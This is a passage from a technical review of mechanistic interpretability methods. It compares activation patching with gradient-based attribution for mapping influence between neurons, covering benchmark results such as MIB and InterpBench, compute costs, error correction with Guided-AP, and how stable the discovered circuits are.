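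Another check is to patch the whole activation vector and compare the effect with that of patching one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common method, trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one such direction changed the verdict on movie reviews three times as much as patching the entire vector just before the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training the direction to match the whole vector's effect, instead of making the answer as likely as possible, removed most of the excess.

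Patching one neuron at a time avoids this illusion because it never transfers variation from one neuron to another, but maps between learned directions need the extra checks.

### Influence without function

A connection can be real and active on ordinary text but still useless. A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the features' output and input directions overlap. This overlap creates weights between units whose interaction serves no purpose, and researchers call these interference weights.

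In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained at Anthropic, with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They calculated the direct connections between its tokens, positions, learned features and output logits, which gave about 331 million weights.

The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can therefore only make the prediction worse, but a map based on weight size would rank it first.

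Turner and colleagues distinguish a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output, from its helpfulness, which is how much it improves the predictions. If a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, then

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of the variance of a

where the model's predicted probabilities weight the variance. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's logit. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the probability is 0.001, it is only 0.002, because the boost barely changes the overall prediction. The effectiveness of the "utions" weight was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

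Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researcher removes the weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. Helpfulness takes much more data to estimate because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone can't separate them. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But nearly half of a large sample of weights had positive average helpfulness, so discarding interference would still leave a very large map, even for this tiny model.

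Direct weights can also mislead when routes cancel each other out. One feature that responds to line breaks in code has its largest positive direct weights from token positions, but a second route through attention almost exactly offsets their effect, leaving a roughly constant input. Someone who looked only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

Perturbing the source neuron can't show whether its influence is interference, because the target responds either way. Path patching can test this by removing only the connection between them while the model runs on ordinary text. If the output hardly changes, the influence has no consequence on that text. If the output changes but the loss doesn't rise, the influence has a consequence but no apparent function. Turner and colleagues could estimate this precisely only because their model was very small.

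### When a neuron is the wrong unit

A neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Suppose u is active on both legal text and Python code and excites v in both, but v's activity helps predict the next word in legal text and has no use in code. The entry for u and v in the influence matrix is correct, but no single description of u explains it, and the average over all text combines an effect that helps prediction with one that doesn't.

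One check is to group the prompts by what activates the source and, for each group, calculate the entry and how much removing the connection changes the loss. If the results differ sharply between groups, the researcher should split the neuron into learned features and measure again. This may not fully solve the problem, since Turner and colleagues report that several of their learned features also had more than one role. Conversely, many neurons can share one computation, each with only a tiny effect. Perturbing them together, in the proportions in which they normally vary, would reveal their combined effect.

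Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gave a general warning about such experiments in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that they were specific to that game. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use.

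Every measurement was correct, the chip had no noise, and its wiring diagram was completely known. The error came from naming a unit after the few behaviours in the test. Researchers can guard against this by using a neuron's supposed role to predict what will happen on tasks not used to make the map. The Donkey Kong label would probably fail on another game that needed the same transistor.

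## How the two approaches score on the same models

Theory doesn't establish which of these errors matter most in real models, so researchers have compared forward and backward methods directly. The results depend heavily on what they held constant and what they counted as the right answer.

A fair comparison uses the same units, prompts and perturbation for both methods. In the three-unit network, zeroing A and patching it can move C in opposite directions, so a forward map made by zeroing units and a backward map made with the patching difference would disagree even if both were exact.

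### Three standards of truth

The most direct standard is exhaustive patching, in which the researcher patches every unit in turn and compares a method's scores with the measured effects. This is the right test for a backward score meant to predict the effect of one intervention. But a forward method that uses the same patches gets a perfect score by definition, so the standard can only compare backward methods with each other. It also misses the influences that patching misses, such as those of redundant sources.

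Another standard is the faithfulness of the recovered circuit, which is how much of the behaviour remains when the researcher keeps the highest-scoring units or connections and ablates everything else. Neither approach is guaranteed to win on this test. It shows whether the selected parts are together enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that any single score is correct. The result also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest.

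Researchers can also build a model around a known circuit and check whether a method finds it. This reveals both missed and false connections. However, these models are small and artificial, and researchers usually know which connections belong to the circuit but not how strong each one should be.

The same methods can do well by one standard and badly by another. Take the two redundant sources P and Q from the previous section and add a weak third source, R:

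D = min(1, P + Q) + 0.1R

All three sources are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, so D is 1.1 on the first and 0 on the second.

| Method | Score for P | Score for Q | Score for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one source at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient on the original prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, all sources moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The plain gradient agrees perfectly with exhaustive patching, while integrated gradients disagree badly with it about P and Q. But if the researcher can keep only one source, patching and the plain gradient both select R, which preserves 0.1 of the original 1.1, or 9%. Integrated gradients select P or Q, either of which preserves 91%. They are also the only method of the three that finds all of D's inputs.

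### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) mainly measures circuit faithfulness. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its four tasks are sentences about names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed contrasting prompt. The units are mostly attention heads and whole MLP layers, and most methods score the connections between them.

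The benchmark defines a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts, and "nothing" is the model with every component patched. If f is 1, the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. It can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

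Since f depends on the size of the circuit, the researchers measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate two areas:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that promote the right answer.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, so it rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

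Exact edge patching, which patches one connection at a time, was feasible for only three combinations of model and task. The table gives the CMD for these three. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit for the name sentences, and shows how often a true connection ranks above a false one (0.5 is chance).

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit |
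|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was slightly better than the other methods on GPT-2 but much worse than EAP on Qwen, even though EAP only estimates the effects that exact patching measures.

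*MIB* offers two explanations. It ran exact patching on fewer examples because the method was slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. The second can't easily explain why plain EAP did better, since EAP also treats connections separately. The small sample seems a more likely cause there, but it doesn't easily explain why exact patching scored 0.28 on the known circuit, since noise should push that score towards 0.5. There may have been a systematic problem, or the known circuit may be small enough for chance to matter.

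Benchmark scores also depend on the perturbation and the units. On GPT-2's name sentences, EAP scored 0.03 when it estimated the effect of values from the contrasting prompt and 0.29 when it estimated that of mean ablation. The first version had an advantage because the final test replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the contrasting prompt. Attribution patching applied to whole units instead of connections scored 0.38, largely because keeping a unit counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. These differences are larger than most of those between the better methods.

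### What the shared task added

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on *MIB*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. These are the CPR scores of some of them, together with the earlier methods, on prompts that the teams could not see:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
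| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Exact patching looks better by this measure. It beat EAP on both sets of name sentences and tied with it on multiple choice, but still lost to EAP-IG on Qwen.

EAP had a CPR of 0.26 and a CMD of 0.15 on Qwen's name sentences, but these scores can't come from the same circuits. CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 0.26 requires a CMD of at least 0.74. The researchers probably ranked connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. If so, EAP identified important connections in Qwen but often got their signs wrong. This would be a serious error in an influence matrix, because it confuses excitation with inhibition.

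Isolating Path Effects is a forward method that removes or replaces the signal along one complete path from input to output. Like exact edge patching, it did well on GPT-2 and much worse on Qwen, so a forward method's success on GPT-2 is weak evidence that it will work on other models. Liu, Li and Wu (2026) also found in *Perturbation Probing* that whether a forward or gradient method did better depended on the model family.

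The hybrid ensemble, which averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores, had the highest CPR in all three columns. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples and chose among the rest by solving an optimization problem. This method had some of the lowest CMD scores, including 0.01 on the name sentences in Qwen, but it scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. They didn't compare how much compute the methods needed.

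### Matryoshka attribution

The method that topped the *MIB* leaderboard in 2026 combines forward interventions with backward passes. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a score s for every unit. At each training step, their program picks a random budget k and gives each unit a weight

α = σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is the constant that makes all the weights add up to k. The unit then outputs α times the value it computes in this run, plus (1 − α) times its value from the contrasting prompt. A backward pass shows how to adjust the scores to keep the right answer ahead. Because the budget keeps changing, the result is a single ranking meant to work for circuits of every size.

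In the example with three sources, a budget of 1 and equal scores would give each source a weight of ⅓, so D would be 0.7. Moving weight from R to P or Q raises D, so training would rank P and Q above R. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because the scores are no longer equal. Their gradients come from runs in which low-scoring units are closer to their contrasting values than high-scoring units are.

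They also introduce a second measure because CPR has two weaknesses. It has no upper limit, so a very high f at one circuit size can offset a low f at another. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Half the area comes from circuits with more than half the units, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

The alternative measure, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the right answer higher, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the units therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

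#### Heads and MLP layers

These scores are averages over twelve model-task combinations, with heads and whole MLP layers as the units. The patching averages are calculated from the twelve separate results.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one unit, contrasting value into original run | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Patching one unit, original value into contrasting run | 63,000–144,000 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
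| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| GIM | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Learned mask with a sparsity penalty | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The direction of patching mattered more than the choice between patching and gradients. Ranking units by copying their original values one at a time into the contrasting run did about as well as ranking them at random. We would expect this if the answer depends on several units together, because restoring only one of them would have little effect.

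In the better direction, patching clearly beat attribution patching but scored slightly below integrated gradients, which took far fewer passes. The whole deficit comes from two bad failures on the name sentences in Gemma and Llama, where patching scored 0.76 and 0.42 and integrated gradients scored 1.59 and 1.52. On the other ten combinations, the two approaches were about equally good at choosing these large units, with averages of 1.27 for patching and 1.25 for integrated gradients.

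Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but MLP layers quite differently. The stronger gradient methods, the learned masks and single-unit patching gave rankings closer to Matryoshka's.

RelP's low score contrasts with its success on MLP neurons in Llama. It treats attention weights as constant, so it ignores a head's effect on where later heads attend. GIM, which propagates attribution through those weights, scored much better. Adding the AtP* corrections to attribution patching made almost no difference, changing CPR by at most 0.03 on the eight combinations where the researchers tested both methods.

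#### A high CPR can mean a poor description

For connections, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. On the official leaderboard, which uses hidden prompts, it scored 5.6, and the next method scored 1.95. But a CPR of 6.59 means the circuits favored the right answer about 6.6 times as strongly as the full model did, averaged over circuit sizes, so their CMD must be at least 5.6, far worse than about 0.75 for a random ranking.

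These circuits therefore promote the answer well but poorly reflect how strongly the model favors it. This is expected, because the training maximized the same logit difference that CPR measures. EAP-IG scored higher on compactness, averaging 0.93 against 0.83.

#### Individual neurons

Arora and colleagues also ranked MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. They used four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, including some about months and hours. The table gives the range of scores for each group.

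| Method | CPR, agreement | CPR, arithmetic | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.51–1.92 | 1.00–1.60 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.27–0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.60–1.94 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.49–0.55 |
| Learned mask with a sparsity penalty | 4.38–7.40 | 1.94–5.09 | 0.24–0.30 | 0.15–0.28 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 5.10–7.66 | 4.41–8.21 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.46–0.52 |

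Integrated gradients matched or beat standard Matryoshka attribution on all eight tasks at finding a small set of neurons that preserves the right answer. A version of Matryoshka trained with more small budgets matched or beat integrated gradients on seven of the eight. Plain attribution patching was nearly as good on agreement but much worse on arithmetic.

This comparison doesn't include forward perturbation. Patching the model's MLP neurons one at a time on a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs. The results rank ways of using gradients, but they don't show whether exact patching would have chosen better neurons.

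### Known circuits, and whether EAP beats ACDC

An early result seemed to favour backward attribution. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a 2024 paper by Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy, reported that EAP did better than ACDC and was much faster. Conmy had also led the work on ACDC.

Later tests don't support such a general claim. On the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* (2024), which were trained to contain known circuits, ACDC found the true circuits about as well as EAP with integrated gradients, with no statistically significant difference. It did substantially better than subnetwork probing, an early method that learns a mask. *MIB* tests ACDC only indirectly, because its exact edge patching measures each connection with all the others intact, while ACDC leaves earlier removals in place. Even so, exact patching's mixed results against EAP give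 no reason to expect one approach to do better in every case.

Each *InterpBench* model performs only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same units. *InterpBench* presents its models as a minimum test, arguing that methods that fail on such simple models won't work on large ones. The *MIB* results cast some doubt on this, because exact edge patching did badly on the known circuit but had the lowest CMD on GPT-2. Passing the test is also limited evidence that a method will work on a language model, because an easy model may lack the conditions that cause the method to fail. For example, interactions between routes were effectively zero in most of the compiled transformers that Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied, but large in GPT-2.

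### Why less accurate scores can find better circuits

A circuit test uses scores only to decide which units to keep. If a method overstates every effect by a factor of three, every entry in an influence matrix would be wrong, but the ranking and the circuit would stay the same. Errors among the lowest-ranked units also rarely matter, since any small circuit leaves them out.

The circuit test also ablates thousands of units together, whereas a patching test changes one. As the example with P, Q and R shows, a method can do better on the circuit test by crediting redundant sources with effects they don't have individually.

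The results for GIM, which estimates joint effects, fit this pattern. Zhang and Wang found it worse than plain attribution patching at predicting single patches, but in the Matryoshka comparison, where the researchers judged whole circuits, its CPR was almost three times as high. The units and prompts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The results for EAP also fit. *MIB* cites the paper by Syed, Rager and Conmy as evidence that attribution patching approximates individual effects poorly, yet the same paper reported that EAP outperformed ACDC.

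Agreement with patching is therefore the better test of a matrix whose entries each give the effect of changing one source. Circuit faithfulness is more useful when the aim is to find a group of sources that together account for a target's activity.

### Output effects and neuron-to-neuron effects

Every benchmark result in this section measures influence on the model's output. Even the scores for connections between internal units measure how much each connection affects that output.

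There is much less evidence about influence on internal units. Ameisen and colleagues came closest to a side-by-side test when they compared their attribution graphs with ablations, but they used learned features instead of neurons, and freezing attention made agreement easier. Knittel and Pfister used individual neurons as targets, but they tested direct contributions calculated from weights and activations. The earlier study of subject-verb agreement in Llama used gradients to score links between neurons, then tested those links by their effect on the output.

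It is hard to guess how the output results would carry over to internal targets. Fewer layers separate a source from an internal target than from the output, so gradients should be more accurate for internal targets. But the output combines the effects of many units, which can smooth out sharp responses that would be obvious in a single neuron near its threshold.

A direct test on a small model would take little compute. For one prompt and one position in GPT-2 small, a full forward map of the MLP neurons would take about six minutes at 100 runs a second, and the backward map would need a similar number of passes.

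## How to combine both under a compute budget and check the map

A full forward map takes minutes on GPT-2 small, but larger models have far more pairs of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons at each token position. There are 496 pairs of layers and 14,336² pairs of neurons for each, so at a single position there are about 1.0 × 10¹¹ pairs in which one neuron could influence the other.

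### What each direction costs

The last layer's neurons have no later neurons to influence, and the first layer's have no earlier ones to respond to. This leaves 444,416 possible sources and as many possible targets. Forward mapping takes one run per source. Backward attribution takes two passes per target, because Llama's neurons are gated and have two inputs each. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the costs for one prompt, in forward passes, are:

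| Map | Forward mapping | Backward attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All sources, all targets | 444,000 | 1.8 million |
| All sources, 100 targets | 444,000 | 400 |
| 100 sources, all targets | 100 | 1.8 million |

For the full map, the forward direction takes about a quarter of the compute that the backward direction does, and it gives measured effects instead of estimates. For 100 targets, the forward direction takes about 1,100 times as much compute as the backward direction. With all sources included, the two take equal compute at about 111,000 targets, or a quarter of the neurons. Averaging gradients over ten points lowers this to about 11,000. Software that skips the weight gradients, which the map doesn't need, reduces the compute for backward passes and raises both target counts.

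In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched every neuron in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, one at a time. This took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt on a single Nvidia L40S GPU, depending on the task. Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of neurons per layer, 14,336. At that speed, patching every source neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take roughly 30 to 65 minutes per prompt, and testing every pair separately would take 12 to 28 years.

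So the full forward map at one position is feasible for a few prompts. Storing it may be harder than computing it, since two inputs for each of 10¹¹ pairs take about 400 gigabytes per prompt in a 16-bit format. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar problem with tables of direct links and suggest keeping only the largest entries. Longer prompts also have more sources, because each neuron counts separately at each position. Counting this way, Kramár and colleagues get 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

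### A workflow for 100 targets

Most studies need only some of the targets, which makes it sensible to search backward and then measure forward. Here is one way to do this for 100 target neurons, with the cost for each pair of prompts:

1. **Screen backward.** Run a backward pass from both inputs of every target, on the original prompt and again on the contrasting one. This takes 400 backward passes, or about 800 forward passes.
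2. **Flag doubtful estimates.** The estimates from the two prompts should be equal and opposite. Where they aren't, rank the source by the larger of the two. The second-order reliability score can catch other errors but is too expensive to calculate for every source.
3. **Measure the top candidates.** Patch the 50 highest-ranked sources for each target and record all 100 targets in every run. This takes at most 5,000 runs, and fewer if the targets share sources.
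4. **Measure a random sample.** Patch 64 random neurons in each of the 31 source layers, for 1,984 runs.
5. **Run controls.** Add random vectors of three typical sizes in each source layer, 20 of each, for 1,860 runs. Sources in the same layer can share these controls.
6. **Test direct links.** Use path patching on the sources with confirmed effects. If there are 500 of them, this takes 500 runs.
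7. **Perturb sets jointly.** Change each target's ten strongest sources together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. This takes 100 runs.
8. **Check on new prompts.** Repeat the measurements for the links in the final map, using prompts that played no part in choosing them.

The first seven steps take about 10,200 forward passes, or 2.3% of what the full forward map needs. At the speeds measured on Gemma, they take 40 to 90 seconds per pair of prompts. Checking 500 sources on 100 new pairs would add three to seven minutes in total.

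The last step matters because a large search is more likely to select sources whose average effect happened to be too high on the first prompts. Their measured effects will tend to shrink on new prompts.

When the target is a neuron's activation, the first step can avoid one source of error with little extra compute. Kramár and colleagues suggest using the gradient to estimate only the change in the neuron's input, then applying the nonlinear function exactly. In the small network, this shows that A switches B on, which the gradient alone does not show.

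Screening backward first also has some direct support. Kramár and colleagues measured the compute needed to find and verify the units with the largest true effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and attribution patching needed less than any forward search they tried. They are less confident about attribution patching for whole layers, where they recommend ordinary patching or, if that takes too many runs, patching units in blocks and then testing the members of the blocks with the largest effects. Their tests used the model's output as the target.

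### Guided-AP

The random sample in step 4 can also improve the estimates for sources that were never patched. Guided-AP, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is based on this idea. Each exact measurement gives the error of one estimate, and other estimates often have similar errors. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors were also biased in one direction, and a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well.

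#### Within one prompt

For a single prompt, the method makes 256 measurements per layer:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and patch eight random neurons from each group.
3. Subtract the estimates from these 64 measured effects, and take the median of the differences.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the largest estimates.
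5. Use the measured effect wherever there is one, and add the median difference to every other estimate.

The median is safer than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are −0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.11, and using the mean would overcorrect most neurons. The median did better in all nine combinations of model and task.

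The baseline was to spend the same amount of time patching more of the largest estimates, with no correction for the rest. Compared with this, Guided-AP reduced the average error by:

| Model | Names | Facts | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

Guided-AP reduced errors that were already small. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.4 to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP lowered this to between 0.7 and 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons on Gemma. Guided-AP adds the same amount to every unmeasured estimate, which can't do much to reveal an important neuron that the gradient missed. Its main benefit is therefore more accurate estimates of the many small effects.

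Guided-AP is also fast, taking one to three seconds per layer on Gemma. Second-order corrections and path averaging, applied to up to 256 neurons per layer, took 19 to 170 seconds and left larger errors. But Guided-AP's advantage over the baseline of patching more neurons depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error below 1% on the name sentences, the baseline needed 2,416 measurements and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, the baseline needed only 32 measurements and was faster. On facts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target.

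Numerical precision accounts for some of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against final outputs computed in 64-bit precision, the reduction on Gemma fell to between 10 and 23%.

#### Across many prompts

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and task, they made 1,600 measurements on 50 groups of prompts and calculated the average error of each measured head. They then added that error to the head's average estimated effect on 100 new groups. For factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79%, although the measurements covered only 13 to 18% of the heads. Using the same measurements directly as average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

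The learned errors can also help choose which heads to measure on each new prompt, but it takes many prompts to save as much compute as the calibration uses. At 100 prompts, the calibration took more compute than it saved in every comparison. At 1,000 prompts, measuring more heads instead was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons and never significantly worse. Where learning did help at the smallest budget, it was projected to make up for the calibration compute after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. Correcting averages did so sooner, after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a map based on a few hundred prompts, the single-prompt version is the better choice.

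#### When the correction misleads

The correction can make estimates worse if the measured errors aren't typical. Using the errors of the largest estimates instead of a random sample saves measurements, because the researcher has to measure those errors anyway. But it raised the average error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks.

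The version for many prompts has a similar problem, because it measures heads on the prompts where their estimates are largest. For the name sentences in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the average effects 52% less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues think this selection probably caused the loss. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true error and is less than twice as large. If an estimate is 0.10 too low, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves one of 0.15.

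All of these results use the output as the target. For a map with 100 internal targets, one random sample can provide a separate median for every target and layer, since each run records all the targets. Grouping the neurons by the size of their estimates would be awkward with so many targets, but uniform random sampling worked about as well on Gemma. The main uncertainty is whether errors for an internal neuron also lean in one direction. The researcher can check this by computing the median from half of the sample and testing whether it improves the estimates for the other half.

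### Bounding the effects that the search missed

The random sample gives a good picture of typical neurons, but it will probably miss a single important one. With 64 of 14,336 neurons measured, any particular neuron has a 0.4% chance of being in the sample. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the units that AtP* did not rank highly, which tests many units in every run:

1. Set aside the highest-ranked units, such as the top 1,024.
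2. Choose a random subset of the remainder, including each unit with a small probability p. They used 1% or 3%.
3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect on the target.
4. Repeat many times with new subsets. If the map covers many prompts, choose a new prompt each time too.
5. For each unit, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
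6. Find the smallest effect size θ for which a statistical test can reject the possibility that any of these units has an effect of θ or more.

The difference in step 5 estimates the unit's own effect, because the other units are equally likely to be in either set of runs. Suppose there are 10,000 runs and p is 3%, so about 300 runs include a given unit. If the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.5/√300, or 0.03. A unit with an estimate of 0.01 then has an upper bound of about 0.08 at 99% confidence.

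The bound for the whole group is the highest of the individual bounds, so it grows with the number of units. Among 444,000 units with no effect, the largest estimate would be nearly five standard errors from zero by chance, which would raise the bound to about 0.2. Four times as many runs would halve the bound. The same runs can provide bounds for all the targets.

Units with opposite effects can cancel within a subset. If the effects simply add, this makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them, because other subsets contain only one of the two units. The bias comes from interactions between units. If units interact only in pairs, then

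expected estimate = unit's own effect + p × sum of its interactions with the other units

Suppose a unit has an effect of 0.2, but each of 1,000 other units reduces that effect by 0.005 when both are patched. With p at 3%, the expected estimate is 0.2 − 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 0.05. The unit would look much less important than it is, and the bound could fall below its true effect. Such interactions are likely in a map of many layers, since overwriting a later unit stops it from passing on a change in an earlier one. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each unit is then patched in fewer runs.

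Averaging over prompts can also hide effects of opposite sign, so a low bound on the average doesn't rule them out. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancel across prompts. They measure this with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of effects over prompts| / (sum of |effects| over prompts)

The ratio is 0 if the effect always has the same sign and 1 if positive and negative effects cancel completely. The researcher can calculate it for every measured link and, where it is high, bound the effect separately for different groups of prompts.

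### Stability across examples and methods

Even accurate measurements can give a different map when the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as estimating an average from a limited sample. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the name sentences, subject-verb agreement and the task of completing a later year. To measure the effect of sampling, they used a bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original examples, with some examples repeated and others left out. They then reran the whole search with EAP or EAP-IG on each dataset.

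They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, have a Jaccard index of 60/140, or 0.43. They also tried paraphrased prompts, different noise levels, and different ways of averaging the scores.

The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Even when Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without approximation, each connection's effect varied widely from one name sentence to the next. EAP and EAP-IG added approximation errors, and choosing a circuit from the average scores amplified the differences.

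Influence depends on the prompt, so variation between prompts isn't necessarily an error. An influence matrix can also be more stable than a circuit. If a circuit keeps only links with an average effect above 0.10, a link whose average moves from 0.101 to 0.099 drops out of the circuit, but its entry in the matrix barely changes. A researcher who stores the effects for each prompt can bootstrap the averages without running the model again.

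#### Consistent components and specific neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied consistency and specificity in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included addition, logic, the name sentences and school science questions. For each task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 examples. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

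They measured consistency as the share of an example's units that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing the accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Consistency, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost, heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
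| Extra accuracy lost, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, three attention heads and 14 whole MLP layers belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Neurons were specific, but few recurred, although those few mattered a great deal on most tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

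The low consistency of neurons is partly due to the strict definition, under which a neuron selected in 40% of the examples does not count at all. But it is still a reason not to describe a neuron map by its averages alone. Reporting how often each link exceeds the control range would help readers distinguish a link that is moderately strong on every prompt from one that is very strong on a few.

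The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect on the circuits. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and MLP layers and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56 for heads and MLP layers. Bootstrapping one method can't detect this disagreement between methods, which is another reason to check the links with forward measurements.

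#### Averaging over paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* tries to make circuits more stable by removing the need for contrasting prompts. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases of each example, then averages each example's gradients to reduce the influence of wording. For each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP, it then finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients across examples.

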